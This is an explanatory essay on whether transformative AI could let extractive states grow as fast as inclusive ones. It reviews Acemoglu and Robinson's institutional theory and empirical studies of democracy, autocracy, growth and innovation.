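# Whether transformative AI would end the economic advantage of inclusive institutions

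## The claim about institutions and what AI might change

Institutional economics explains why some countries are rich and others poor by their institutions, the rules that determine who may own property, open a business or hold power. Its best-known claim is that countries that spread power and opportunity widely grow faster in the long run than countries run by a narrow elite for its own benefit. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson brought that claim to general readers in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). They and their colleague Simon Johnson received the 2024 prize in economic sciences for work on how institutions form and affect prosperity (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024*, 2024).

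The claim rests mostly on an elite's need for other people to invest, invent and work. People do these things badly when they expect to lose the proceeds. Transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most or all human intellectual work on a scale that changes how the whole economy grows, might weaken that dependence. If it did, a state could perhaps keep its elite in charge and still grow as fast as a free one.

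### Inclusive and extractive institutions

Korea is the book's clearest example. In 1945 the two halves of the country had much the same culture and standard of living. By the late 1990s a tenfold gap in living standards had opened. The North had outlawed private property and banned markets, while Southerners could own property, borrow from banks and open almost any business.

Acemoglu and Robinson call economic institutions inclusive when most people enjoy secure property, unbiased courts, basic public services and the freedom to choose a career or start a firm. Extractive economic institutions take income from one part of society for the benefit of another. Barbados in 1680 counts as extractive because most of its people lacked these rights. The island had secure property and enforceable contracts, but almost 39,000 of its roughly 60,000 inhabitants were slaves, and 29 of its 40 judges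 and justices of the peace were large planters.

Acemoglu and Robinson call political institutions inclusive when they are "sufficiently centralized and pluralistic", and extractive when they lack either quality. They class Somalia's as extractive because, although its clans shared power widely, no state could keep order or protect shops.

Inclusive therefore does not mean democratic. Elected leaders can plunder, as several did in Argentina, and a dictator can preside over fairly inclusive economic rules, as General Park Chung-hee did in South Korea when he steered credit to successful private firms after taking power in a 1961 coup. Acemoglu and Robinson think regular elections make inclusive politics more likely but don't guarantee it. Many statistical tests of their theory compare democracies with autocracies, which is somewhat different from comparing inclusive institutions with extractive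 ones.

### Growth by copying and growth by invention

A poor country can grow for a long time by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere. Economists call this catch-up growth. Frontier growth comes from new technology, because the most advanced countries have no one ahead of them to copy.

Acemoglu and Robinson accept that extractive states can grow. Rulers can push resources into productive activities that they control, as Caribbean planters did with sugar and Soviet planners did by shifting resources from farms to factories. A ruler who feels secure can also loosen the economic rules while keeping political power, as Park did in South Korea and the Communist Party did in China under Deng Xiaoping. Growth of either kind can last for decades. Acemoglu and Robinson predict that it stalls once the state runs out of easy ways to shift resources and technology to borrow, because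 further growth then requires invention, which ruins established firms and threatens those in power. They argue that infighting also threatens growth, because rivals keep trying to seize the state and the wealth it extracts.

They expected China's growth to slow around the time it reached a middle-income standard of living, though they thought it could continue if political institutions became inclusive first, as in South Korea. The forecast has no date, and the condition makes it hard to refute, since anyone can redescribe a country that keeps growing as more inclusive than it looked. They also allow that the Soviet Union, by pouring resources into its military, pulled ahead of the United States for a while in the space and nuclear race. An extractive state can evidently reach the frontier in a few chosen fields while the rest of its economy lags.

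It also matters whether an advantage lies in the level of income or in its growth rate. A reform that makes a country 20 per cent richer than it would have been, but then leaves it growing at its old pace, has a one-time level effect. If the reform instead raises growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year, the country is about twice as rich after seventy years as it would have been, and the difference keeps widening. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, puts average income in the 12 richest countries at about 63 times that in the 11 poorest. A growth gap of roughly two percentage points a year would produce that ratio in two centuries from an equal start. AI that only helped extractive states copy faster would raise their income level but might leave their long-run growth rate unchanged.

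Economists measure technology's contribution to growth largely by subtracting from output growth the part that more capital and labour can account for, weighting each by its share of national income. If output grows by 5 per cent, capital by 8 and labour by 1, and capital earns 40 per cent of income and labour 60, the remainder is 5 − 3.2 − 0.6, or 1.2 per cent. This remainder is growth in total factor productivity, the usual gauge of technology and efficiency. It also includes anything omitted or mismeasured, so Acemoglu checks it against a more direct measure, the share of a country's exports that consists of advanced-technology products. On both measures, former colonies with a weaker rule of law do worse. AI will complicate the calculation because chips and data centres count as capital. An economy that grew by adding artificial workers might therefore show large capital growth and little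 change in productivity.

### Four reasons why growth might need inclusive institutions

A baker will not buy a second oven if an official can take over the bakery as soon as it does well. Acemoglu and Robinson give a similar account of the Kingdom of Kongo, where farmers learned of the plough but did not adopt it because the king and his nobles would have seized the extra harvest. Some moved their villages away from the roads to escape plunder. A ruler cannot solve this problem by announcing good intentions, because the investor spends first and the ruler decides afterwards whether to seize the gains. Economists call this the holdup problem. Safe investment requires a credible commitment, which is a promise that investors believe because breaking it would be impossible or would harm the ruler. AI would remove the holdup problem only if it let the state finance and run production without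 private investors, or if it could somehow bind the ruler to the promise.

Creative destruction is growth in which new firms and methods ruin old ones, along with the people who profited from them. A ride-hailing app can make a taxi licence nearly worthless, and a town where the mayor's brother owns the licences may never get the app. In his lecture Acemoglu separates two motives for blocking. Sometimes the elite would lose income. At other times it would gain income but fears losing power, and he sets this second case out as a calculation. By blocking the technology the elite keeps an income of C every year. By allowing it, the elite earns a higher income, A, this year, but runs a risk p of losing power and earning only B, which is less than C, ever after. Write δ for the weight the elite gives to next year relative to this one. It blocks the technology when

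δ > (A − C) / (p × (A − B)).

If incomes A, B and C are 120, 60 and 100, and the discount factor δ is 0.95, the elite blocks when it sees more than about a 35 per cent chance (p) of losing power. A more patient elite is more likely to block, because it gives more weight to the future income it could lose. AI would remove this mechanism only if it pushed p close to zero and let the elite keep enough of the gains.

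The argument about scattered knowledge comes more from the lecture than from the 2012 book. A grocer knows that the school across the road closes early on Fridays, so he orders fewer sandwiches for that day. Millions of such facts are spread among different people, and Acemoglu cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who based his case for freedom on how few of them any one person knows. Acemoglu himself emphasises experiments. He argues that a top-down system tries too few ideas, even when its rulers sincerely want new technology. His 2022 study with Yang and Zhou found that researchers in Chinese universities changed their topics to win favour with the deans and department heads who controlled resources and promotions. To end this advantage of inclusive institutions, AI would have to gather or rediscover the scattered knowledge in one place and test as many rival ideas as free people would,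 without biasing the results towards the ruler's preferences.

Inclusive institutions also help growth by letting more people develop and use their talents. A girl with a gift for mathematics is unlikely to end up designing drugs if her teacher rarely turns up. Acemoglu and Robinson write of "potential Bill Gateses" who spend their lives as uneducated farmers or army conscripts, and they credit American inventiveness partly to schools that reached most teenagers. AI would remove this advantage by doing the inventive work itself, so that growth no longer depended on how many citizens a state educated and left free to choose their work.

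AI threatens some of these more than others. Talent and scattered knowledge matter because human brainpower is scarce and dispersed, and AI relieves that scarcity. Safe investment and creative destruction depend on how people with power behave, specifically whether a ruler will keep a promise and whether those at the top will tolerate a technology that enriches somebody else. More intelligence does not obviously settle either question.

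### Two ways the advantage could end

Inclusive states have an economic advantage in that they grow faster than extractive ones, and AI could close this gap in two ways. Extractive states might speed up because AI supplies what their citizens could not, in which case the theory that inclusive institutions lead to faster growth would no longer hold. Or inclusive states might lose the features that made them inclusive, and slow down. The theory would then still hold, but these countries would be among the extractive states that it predicts will grow more slowly.

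Free states have lost inclusive institutions before. In thirteenth- and fourteenth-century Venice, a few patrician families used their wealth to monopolize politics and undid the institutions behind the city's inventiveness. Acemoglu thinks the United States might have gone the same way around 1900, when a handful of firms such as Standard Oil dominated their industries, if reformers had not won antitrust laws and a federal income tax. He now sees a comparable danger in AI. Jake Angelo (2026), in *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’ warns U.S. democracy won’t survive*, reports his view that American democracy will not survive if the country follows a course that destroys jobs and widens inequality. MIT Sloan's *Drawing a line from colonialism to artificial intelligence* reports that Johnson warned in his Nobel address that automation without new tasks for people would push many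 workers, in rich countries too, to the bottom of the labour market.

The job figures do not yet give this argument much support. Angelo counts 1.2 million layoffs by American companies in 2025 and attributes a little over 50,000 of them, about 4 per cent, directly to AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied in the same article that technology has always destroyed jobs and that people have found better ones. His reply is reasonable for past machines but weaker for AI that could also do the new jobs.

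### Whether elites would still need citizens

*Tearing at the Seams?* (Moritz von Knebel, 2026) connects the two routes in a review of the literature on why democracy arose and lasted. On this account, elites gave ordinary people the vote largely because they needed them as soldiers, as wartime taxpayers and later as educated workers. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. Democracies then spread because they outperformed autocracies at innovation, fighting wars and processing information.

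Von Knebel argues that automation weakens both the elite's reason for sharing power and the performance advantage of inclusive institutions. An elite with automated factories and weapons no longer needs a large educated workforce or a mass army, so it gains nothing by sharing power. Rising inequality also gives the rich more to lose from redistribution, so they fight it harder, which raises inequality further. Among the performance advantages, von Knebel thinks the one in information processing is the most likely to disappear, since AI could let a central government process volumes of data that overwhelmed Soviet planners. He sees no obvious reason why democracies would be better at innovation once AI systems do most of the inventing. He also thinks automated armies could protect autocrats against coups, which would reduce the infighting that Acemoglu and Robinson count among the weaknesses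 of extractive states.

Von Knebel's account of why elites might stop needing citizens is stronger than his claim about innovation, which is thinly argued. He assumes that whoever has the AI gets the growth, and overlooks that an official could keep a new product off the market to protect a cousin who sells the old one. He also gives little attention to investors' fear of confiscation, and he admits that the historical record offers small samples and many confounding factors. Even if he is right that democracies would lose their economic advantage, equal performance alone would not bring them down. Their collapse would also depend on inequality and on what elites choose to do about it.

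Von Knebel mostly considers how automation affects institutions once it arrives. In his December 2024 lecture, Acemoglu also considers how institutions affect automation, since they help determine which technologies get built. In his model, innovators choose how far production relies on capital instead of labour, and subsidies and the technology industry's beliefs both influence that choice. He attributes 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the American wage structure since 1980 to automation, which he regards as a choice companies made. AI could also be used to automate work, or it could go into tools that make workers more productive. He compares the present to the nineteenth century, when industrial technology widened the gap between inclusive and extractive countries because only some of them were ready to use it.

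Part of this argument depends on how good AI becomes. Acemoglu calls automation excessive when firms replace people who would have done the job more productively. If AI does most intellectual work better and more cheaply than people, little automation will be excessive in that sense, and the case for steering it will have to be based on who gains income and power. A country can also copy what others have built without choosing the direction of the technology itself. In a 2025 Taipei Times column, Acemoglu described the Chinese company DeepSeek's early success as a feat of engineering that used methods Americans had pioneered. He judged it "far from conclusive" as proof that extractive institutions can match inclusive ones at innovation.

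Acemoglu's own equations also give von Knebel some support. In the model, the elite takes a fraction μ of workers' pay, workers respond by working less, and output shrinks to (1 − μ)^((1 − α)/(α + φ)) of what it would have been. Here α is capital's share of income before the elite takes anything, and φ measures how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. If φ is 1, as in Acemoglu's plotted example, and the elite takes half of all wages, output falls by about 26 per cent when capital's share is 40 per cent. It falls by less than 2 per cent when capital's share is 95 per cent, as it might be in a heavily automated economy. A ruler therefore loses very little by taking workers' pay once production hardly needs their labour. The formula does not cover taking from investors, though, because the model treats the stock of capital as given and puts all of it in the elite's hands, so nobody has to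 decide whether to trust the state enough to invest.

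## Do countries grow faster after becoming democratic?

AI can end the growth advantage of inclusive institutions only if that advantage exists. Comparing rich and poor countries is not enough to show that it does, because prosperity may produce good institutions rather than result from them. A rich country can more easily afford honest courts and a working parliament.

In 2001 Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson tried to get round this problem by using the death rates of early European settlers. They argued that Europeans moved to the healthier colonies and built institutions there that protected people like themselves, while in the deadlier ones they mostly set up institutions to extract wealth. Both kinds of institution outlasted colonial rule. Fevers among soldiers two centuries ago should have no direct effect on incomes today, so any link between the two should be due to institutions. They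 found that institutions had a large effect on income. Once they accounted for this effect, African countries were no poorer than others.

David Albouy, another economist, challenged the death rates in 2012. Only 28 of the 64 countries had their own figures, and the original study had borrowed the other 36 from places with supposedly similar diseases. Most of the rates also came from soldiers on campaign, who had worse shelter and hygiene than soldiers in barracks and, Albouy argued, died more often even without fighting. When he dropped the 36 countries and adjusted for which rates came from campaigns, the result was no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that his finding depended largely on one country, Gambia, and that campaign death rates were not systematically higher.

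In *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2025) surveyed 352 experts, most of whom had cited one of the papers or similar work. On a scale from −10 for full agreement with the original study to 10 for full agreement with Albouy, the average answer was 0.76. About 51 per cent leaned towards Albouy, 38 per cent leaned towards the original study and the rest answered zero. Yet the same experts overwhelmingly accepted the general claim that institutions matter for development, so their belief in it evidently does not depend on the evidence from settler deaths.

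### Following countries through a change of regime

A later study avoids colonial history by comparing each country with itself. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They counted a country as democratic when Freedom House, an organization that rates political rights, called it at least partly free and Polity, an academic dataset, also gave it a positive score. Their records contain 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves back. They then estimated this equation:

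y(c,t) = b·D(c,t) + g₁·y(c,t−1) + g₂·y(c,t−2) + g₃·y(c,t−3) + g₄·y(c,t−4) + k(c) + w(t) + e(c,t)

Here y is the logarithm of income per head in country c and year t, and D is 1 in a democracy and 0 otherwise. The country effect k accounts for a country's fixed characteristics, such as its coastline or colonial past. The year effect w accounts for shocks common to all countries, such as a jump in the oil price, and e is the remaining variation. The main coefficient, b, is the immediate effect of democracy on income.

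The equation includes four years of past income because countries often become democratic during a slump. A researcher who compares income before and after the change may blame democracy for a slump that began earlier, while one who compares growth rates may credit it with a recovery that would have happened anyway. With past income in the equation, b should capture only what the slump and the usual recovery cannot explain. This works if countries that democratize would otherwise have grown like other countries with the same recent past, which Acemoglu and colleagues call a strong assumption.

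They estimate b at 0.787 per cent. Much of one year's extra income carries over into the next, since the four g coefficients sum to 0.963, so the gain builds up to 0.787 / (1 − 0.963), or about 21 per cent. After 25 years the country has gained about 17 per cent. The 95 per cent range for the long-run gain is wide, at roughly 7 to 35 per cent. Two other methods give similar answers. One compares democratizers with autocracies that had similar recent incomes, and the other uses regional waves, in which a country becomes more likely to democratize because others in its region just have.

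The gain from becoming democratic is a one-time rise in the level of income, spread over about a generation. A gain of 20 per cent over 25 years adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. AI would cancel it if, over the same period, it raised annual growth in autocracies by 0.7 percentage points more than in democracies.

Acemoglu and colleagues also looked for the source of the gain. After democratization, more children went to school, fewer children died, tax revenue rose, and governments passed more economic reforms. Investment and trade also seemed to rise and unrest seemed to fall, but the evidence for these changes was weaker. The researchers found no effect on total factor productivity, which fits poorly with the theory that free societies produce better technology. But most countries in the sample were far from the technological frontier and had more to gain from literate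 workers than from inventing new technology.

Their measure also leaves out much of what makes institutions inclusive. Acemoglu and colleagues remark that a democratized North Korea would not turn into South Korea. Its politics would move closer to those of the average electoral democracy in 2010, a group that included countries with corruption and weak states, such as Bangladesh and Nepal.

### How well the result survives retesting

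The equation assumes that democracy has the same effect in every country. Eberhardt (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, a comment with the same title as the original paper, tested how much the results depend on which countries and years are included. The 21 per cent estimate barely changed when he removed countries with short records, but it fell to 12.5 per cent and lost statistical significance when he ended the data in 1999. The regional-wave estimate was more fragile. Eberhardt (2019) reports in *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development* that removing just Turkmenistan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan, about 1 per cent of the observations, made it statistically insignificant.

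Eberhardt then used a method that lets each country respond differently to democracy and to shocks from abroad. The final version, *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* (Eberhardt 2022), estimates an average long-run gain of 10 per cent, about half the original figure. *Democracy Doesn't Always Happen Over Night* (Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt 2024) treats democratization as a two-stage process instead of a single event and finds stronger long-run effects. Countries that had gone through repeated episodes of democratization without a change of regime gained less once they became democracies.

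There are fewer than 200 countries, and most change regime once or twice at most, so studies can also miss a real effect. In *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, Doucette (2024) estimated how large an effect must be for studies to detect it. He randomly paired one country's income history with another's political history, which removed any true connection, and then raised income by a chosen percentage in the democratic years. He repeated this 10,000 times for each percentage and counted how often a standard regression detected the added effect. Even with about 180 countries and data from 1800 onwards, democracy had to make countries about 16 per cent richer for the regression to detect the effect four times in five. With 75 countries, the figure was 24 per cent.

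Most published estimates are smaller than that. Doucette converts the result of Acemoglu and colleagues into an average gain of about 15 per cent, because many democracies in their data were too young to have had the full gain. His own 2,400 variants of the regression gave an average of 9 per cent. Published estimates from weak data also tend to be exaggerated. If the true effect is 12 per cent, the statistically significant estimates overstate it by about a fifth on average, and researchers tend to publish significant estimates. The equation of Acemoglu and colleagues includes more years of past income than the ones Doucette tested, so his thresholds do not apply to it exactly. Still, a true gain nearer 10 per cent than 20 would fit both his simulations and Eberhardt's retest.

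Doucette's simulations also cast doubt on comparisons between groups of countries. Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that democracy helps poor countries less than rich ones. But even when Doucette gave democracy no effect in one group of countries and a double effect in the other, the regression did not reliably detect the difference.

### Slower democracies and inflated figures

Narita (2025), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, finds that democracy has become harmful to economic growth. Across 159 countries, a rise of one standard deviation on an index of electoral democracy, roughly from Mozambique's score to Mexico's, lowered growth by 2.2 percentage points a year between 2001 and 2019. Narita attributes this to many democracies turning to populism and protectionism, which hurt trade and investment.

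That estimate is too large to take at face value. The United States and China are three standard deviations apart on the index, so it implies that politics alone made American growth about 6.6 percentage points a year slower than China's. That is close to the whole gap between them in those years, which leaves almost no room for the fact that poorer countries can grow faster by catching up. Controlling for initial income changed Narita's results little, but his method relies on historical stand-ins for democracy, such as settler mortality (which Albouy criticized), colonial legal systems and the spread of European languages. Each could affect growth in many ways unrelated to elections. Narita's statistical checks found no evidence of this, but such checks work poorly when all the stand-ins share the same flaw.

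Narita's finding and the 2019 finding by Acemoglu and colleagues can both be true. Narita compares countries that were already democratic with countries that were not, while Acemoglu and colleagues follow countries that changed from one to the other. Old democracies could have grown slowly in the same years that new ones gained from democratizing. When Narita looked at changes in democracy, he again found a negative association with growth, but he says the data lacked the statistical power to establish causation.

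Autocracies may overstate their economic growth. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* summarizes a study by the economist Luis Martínez, who compared official GDP figures with satellite measurements of light at night in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Light at night rises with economic activity and is hard for governments to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent. Differences in economic structure and level of development did not explain the discrepancy, which was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate.

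The Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* explains that autocracies inflate their figures for public investment and government consumption, but not for trade, which outsiders can check. An autocracy's spending on AI would fall into the inflated categories, so its official growth figures will be a poor guide to whether that spending pays off.

If Martínez is right, studies like that of Acemoglu and colleagues probably understate the benefit of democracy, because reported growth drops when a new government stops inflating it. But false figures cannot explain Narita's result, because he found a similar slowdown in the lights themselves, of 2.3 points a year from 2001 to 2013.

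### Party rule and one-man rule

A yes-or-no measure of democracy puts Singapore under the People's Action Party in the same category as Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) distinguish personalist autocracies from institutionalized ones. In a personalist autocracy, such as Mobutu's, one person or a tiny group makes decisions without effective checks. In an institutionalized autocracy, such as Singapore or Mexico during its long period of one-party rule, a party, legislature or other lasting body constrains the ruler.

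How harshly a regime treats its people is separate from how institutionalized it is. The Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao allowed little political competition but were relatively institutionalized. Venezuela under Hugo Chávez still held elections, yet power lay with one man.

Between 1961 and 2010, annual growth averaged 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist autocracies. Growth varied far more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies. Some autocratic economies grew very fast, while others collapsed.

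Averages like these could reflect other differences between the countries, so Blattman and colleagues used the equation from the 2019 study. They replaced D with two indicators, one for any autocracy and one for personalist autocracy. The coefficient on the first measures how institutionalized autocracies differ from democracies, and the coefficient on the second measures the additional loss under personalist rule.

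Scholars disagree about which countries are autocracies, so Blattman and colleagues began with eight competing classifications. Two depend mainly on whether voters choose the legislature and the executive in multiparty elections. Four, including those of Freedom House and Polity, combine many judgements about a regime. The last two, one from the 2019 study, merge Freedom House's ratings with Polity's. Under five of the eight classifications, a move from democracy to autocracy lowers income by 0.5 to 0.8 per cent in the first year, while under the other three there is no significant difference.

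Part of the disagreement comes from missing data, since two of the codings that show no penalty leave out small countries and have gaps for larger ones. It also matters how regimes that mix elections with authoritarian rule are treated. Blattman and colleagues count these regimes as autocracies, and under some codings the penalty shrinks when they are dropped. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2022) offer a possible reason in *The Political U*. In 162 countries from 1960 to 2018, they found that these mixed regimes did worse than both democracies and full autocracies, mainly because of political instability, and lowered long-run income by about 20 per cent.

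Personalism is even harder to measure. Blattman and colleagues tried six measures, one of them with two codings of autocracy. The table gives the estimated percentage difference in income in the first year after a transition to personalist rule. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

| Measure of personalism | Compared with institutionalized autocracy | Compared with democracy |
|---|---|---|
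| Power consolidation, election-based coding of autocracy | −0.99* | −0.96* |
| Power consolidation, coding from the 2019 study | −1.10* | −1.15* |
| Regime category (personalist or partly so) | −0.64 | −0.24 |
| Ruler's hold over party and security forces | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Constraints on the executive | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Presidentialism | +0.23 | +0.03 |
| Veto players | −0.86* | −0.90* |

Power consolidation includes how many offices the ruler holds, whether relatives also hold office, and how independent the ruler is of the party and army. The veto-player measure counts the branches of government that can block a policy change. Presidentialism measures how far courts, auditors and legislators fail to restrain the executive.

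The penalty therefore appears in three of the seven regressions, and two of those three use the same measure of personalism. Blattman and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes autocracy slows growth should also believe that the damage is concentrated in personalist regimes. In the three regressions that show a penalty, personalist regimes do worse than both democracies and institutionalized autocracies. These results hold up when the researchers leave out the planned economies, drop one country at a time, or allow for changes of leader. If income carries over from year to year as in the 2019 study, a first-year loss of about 1 per cent would grow to roughly a quarter of income in the long run.

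The weak point is how regimes are classified. Most correlations among the six measures of personalist rule are around 0.2, whereas the eight codings of autocracy correlate at 0.73 or more. All six measures classify Augusto Pinochet's Chile as personalist at some point, but they disagree about Mao's China and about Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs. Blattman and colleagues think the measures designed specifically for autocracies suit the question best, but only one of those three shows a significant penalty.

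The claim that institutionalized autocracies match democracies is also uncertain. With the election-based coding and the power-consolidation measure, the estimated difference between them is 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error of almost 0.7 either way. The data are therefore still consistent with a penalty of 0.6 per cent, the same coding's estimate for autocracies as a whole.

Autocracies may also overstate their growth in official statistics. If both kinds overstated it by Martínez's 35 per cent, the true average for institutionalized autocracies would be about 1.7 per cent instead of 2.31, well behind the democracies, and the personalist average would be about 1 per cent. The correction is rough because Martínez studied a shorter period and did not separate the two kinds of autocracy. Blattman and colleagues found no consistent sign that personalist regimes report their income differently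 from institutionalized ones. That supports the comparison between the two kinds but does not show that either reports as honestly as a democracy.

### What drives the personalist penalty

The apparent causes depend on how personalism is measured. When it is measured by power consolidation, private investment is lower under personalist rule but public investment is not. This fits the holdup problem, since a ruler whom no party can restrain has trouble convincing business owners that their property is safe. The chance of a riot in a given year is also about nine percentage points higher, against an average of 25 per cent. When personalism is measured by veto players, it is instead associated with lower school enrolment, higher child mortality, weaker tax collection and more civil war. Inflation, trade and market reform differ little under either measure.

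Personalist rulers may also make worse decisions, because they surround themselves with loyal subordinates who tell them what they want to hear. Blattman and colleagues discuss this possibility but don't test it directly.

Total factor productivity is lower in personalist than in institutionalized autocracies under both measures. When personalism is measured by power consolidation, productivity is about the same in personalist autocracies as in democracies, so it is higher in institutionalized autocracies than in either. The productivity data cover only 108 countries, and a poor country's productivity mostly reflects how well it uses technology invented elsewhere, so these results are weak evidence about which regimes invent more. But they don't support the idea that democracies' growth comes from better technology.

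Acemoglu and Robinson could fairly claim that part of the result supports their theory. A party that can overrule or remove its leader spreads power more widely than a court of relatives and bodyguards, even if voters have no say. On that reading, limits on the ruler matter more for growth than elections do.

### Which autocracies AI would have to help

If the growth gap is between kinds of autocracy rather than between autocracies and democracies, a well-organized party state does not need AI to keep pace with the average democracy. By official figures, such states already did so between 1960 and 2010, largely through catch-up growth. AI would matter to them once they had little left to copy and had to develop new technology to keep growing.

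A personalist ruler would need AI to offset poor public services and unrest, and also to let the state do without private investors. Cheap AI tutors and doctors could in principle make up for bad schools and clinics, but a ruler who neglects schools because he gains nothing from educated citizens has just as little reason to pay for AI tutors.

AI could also turn institutionalized autocracies into personalist ones. Rulers tolerate a party or army command that can restrain them partly because they need its members to govern and fight, and AI could reduce that need. Von Knebel expects automated armies to make autocracies more stable by protecting rulers against coups. The evidence on personalism suggests that this could also slow growth, because the people who might remove a ruler can also stop him from seizing a factory. Blattman and colleagues point out that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping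 have already dismantled many of the checks on their power, but their data end in 2010, before Xi took office, so they can't be used to estimate the effect on China's growth. In an AI economy, any harm to growth from such a change would depend on how much growth still came from private investors, who can refuse to invest.

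## Do freer countries invent more?

How much AI threatens the economic advantage of inclusive institutions depends partly on how much of that advantage comes from invention. If a country grows faster after democratizing because its engineers invent more, machines that invent could give an autocracy the same growth without the freedom. But if the country grows faster because more of its children finish school and fewer of them die, such machines would leave most of the advantage in place.

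The evidence that democracy improves schooling and health is much firmer. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that democratization eventually raised primary-school enrolment by more than a fifth and cut child mortality by about 30 per cent. Their long-run estimate for total factor productivity is a fall of 2.9 per cent, but the margin of error is almost 8 points either way, so it does not rule out a modest gain from better technology. They warn that growth may have caused some of the improvements in schooling and health, since a richer government can build more schools.

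### Which freedoms raise income

*How Does Democracy Cause Growth?* (Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, 2024) estimates how each part of democracy, such as freedom of expression or clean elections, affects income, using data on 157 countries from 1959 to 2018. Each country has a yearly score for each part, based on experts' ratings. The paper counts a country as gaining free expression when its score rises above the average for the whole sample. It uses the countries that never cross that line to measure the shocks that hit every country. It estimates a separate effect for each country that does cross it, so it can plot the gain in income against the number of years since the change.

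For liberal democracy as a whole, the gain becomes statistically significant after about 17 years and exceeds 20 per cent after 45. It rises almost in a straight line, which they interpret as a permanent addition to growth of around half a percentage point a year. Invention would be a natural explanation for a permanent addition, because a country can keep inventing long after all its children are in school. But a one-time gain that arrives slowly would look much the same over 45 years, and the total is close to the one-time gain of 21 per cent that Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2019.

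Three of the parts have effects that grow with time: freedom of expression, freedom to form parties and civic groups, and a legislature that can hold the government to account. Independent courts help a great deal for about thirty years and then stop adding anything. Clean elections add a steady 5 per cent or so. The rule of law, defined here as equality before the law and individual liberties, has no separate effect. This doesn't necessarily count against the view that growth depends on investors' trust, because independent courts also protect investors and their early effect probably includes some of the benefit of safe property.

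The ranking of these freedoms is uncertain. Averaged over all the countries that acquired it, free expression raises income by 3 per cent, with a standard error of 2.5. Neither this effect nor the average effect of freedom of association is statistically significant. The evidence for both comes from countries that have had them for decades. In an earlier version of the paper, Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2023) listed clean elections among the three long-run drivers and found that the effect of freedom of association faded after a decade or two. Free expression and legislative checks appear in both lists.

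Free expression could raise income because inventors learn from one another or because newspapers expose officials who steal. Researchers cannot separate these two effects using income figures alone, so others have studied invention directly.

### Popper's hypothesis and the patent record

The classic reason for expecting free countries to invent more comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that knowledge grows when people propose ideas and others are free to point out the mistakes. A government that punishes criticism will go on making errors that someone could have corrected. Economists have turned this into the "Popper hypothesis" that democracy promotes innovation. This stretches Popper's argument slightly, because it concerns criticism more than elections, and a country can have one without much of the other.

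Autocracies may have their own advantage, because they can direct money and scientists towards a national priority without much argument. *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) cites China and Vietnam as countries that became innovative quickly under authoritarian rule.

Democracies produce more innovation than autocracies, but they are also richer, which could explain the difference. In *Does democracy cause innovation?*, Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017) asked whether countries patent more after they democratize. Using data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010, they compared changes in patenting in countries whose regime changed with changes in countries whose regime did not. They found no direct positive effect of democracy on the number of patents, on how often later patents cited them, or on their originality, which reflects the range of earlier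 technology they drew on.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, which covers 132 countries from 1980 to 2017. They counted patent and trademark applications, and used a statistical method meant to separate democracy's effect on invention from any effect of invention on democracy.

The teams disagree partly because they counted patents differently. Seo and Lee (2024), in *Does Democracy Spur Technological Innovation?*, point out that Wang and colleagues included applications by foreigners, who often file for a patent in a country simply to sell there. A country that opened its market could then look more inventive without inventing anything more. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using American patents, since one office judges them all by the same standard. Seo and Lee object that Gao and colleagues' method did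 not suit patent counts, which are whole numbers and include many zeros.

Seo and Lee's own test uses a statistical model for counts to compare American patents across 101 countries from 1997 to 2018. Democracies received about 47 per cent more patents than autocracies with similar income, population, trade and research spending. When Seo and Lee compared each country with itself over time, the difference shrank to about 6 per cent. Most of the gap therefore reflects lasting differences between countries, which could include old universities or a long habit of open debate, rather than recent changes of regime. The 6 per cent estimate is also less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests, because models of this type tend to understate uncertainty when counts vary as widely as patents do. However, if democracies invent more because they spend more on research, holding research spending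 constant understates their advantage.

Few poor countries patent much. *Democracy's limited impact on innovation* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2024) studied 61 developing countries using a broader index that also covers creative goods and online content. It found no statistically significant link between democracy and innovation from 2013 to 2020. But eight years is a short time for a freer press or a better university to produce results. The income gains in Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt's study took about 17 years to become detectable.

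### Access to information

Yoon and colleagues suspected that democracy helps invention indirectly. Using data on 121 countries from 2000 to 2010, they estimated how much democracy improves press freedom and how much press freedom raises the number of American patents, then multiplied the two. A country that moves up 12 points on a scale from −10 to 10, roughly the change from autocracy to democracy, gains about 6 per cent more patents through a freer press. The same calculation for market-friendly rules, such as secure property and light regulation, gives only about 1 per cent, which is not statistically significant. Press freedom and market-friendly rules need separate measures because a country can have one without the other. Singapore, for example, has some of the world's most open markets but heavy censorship.

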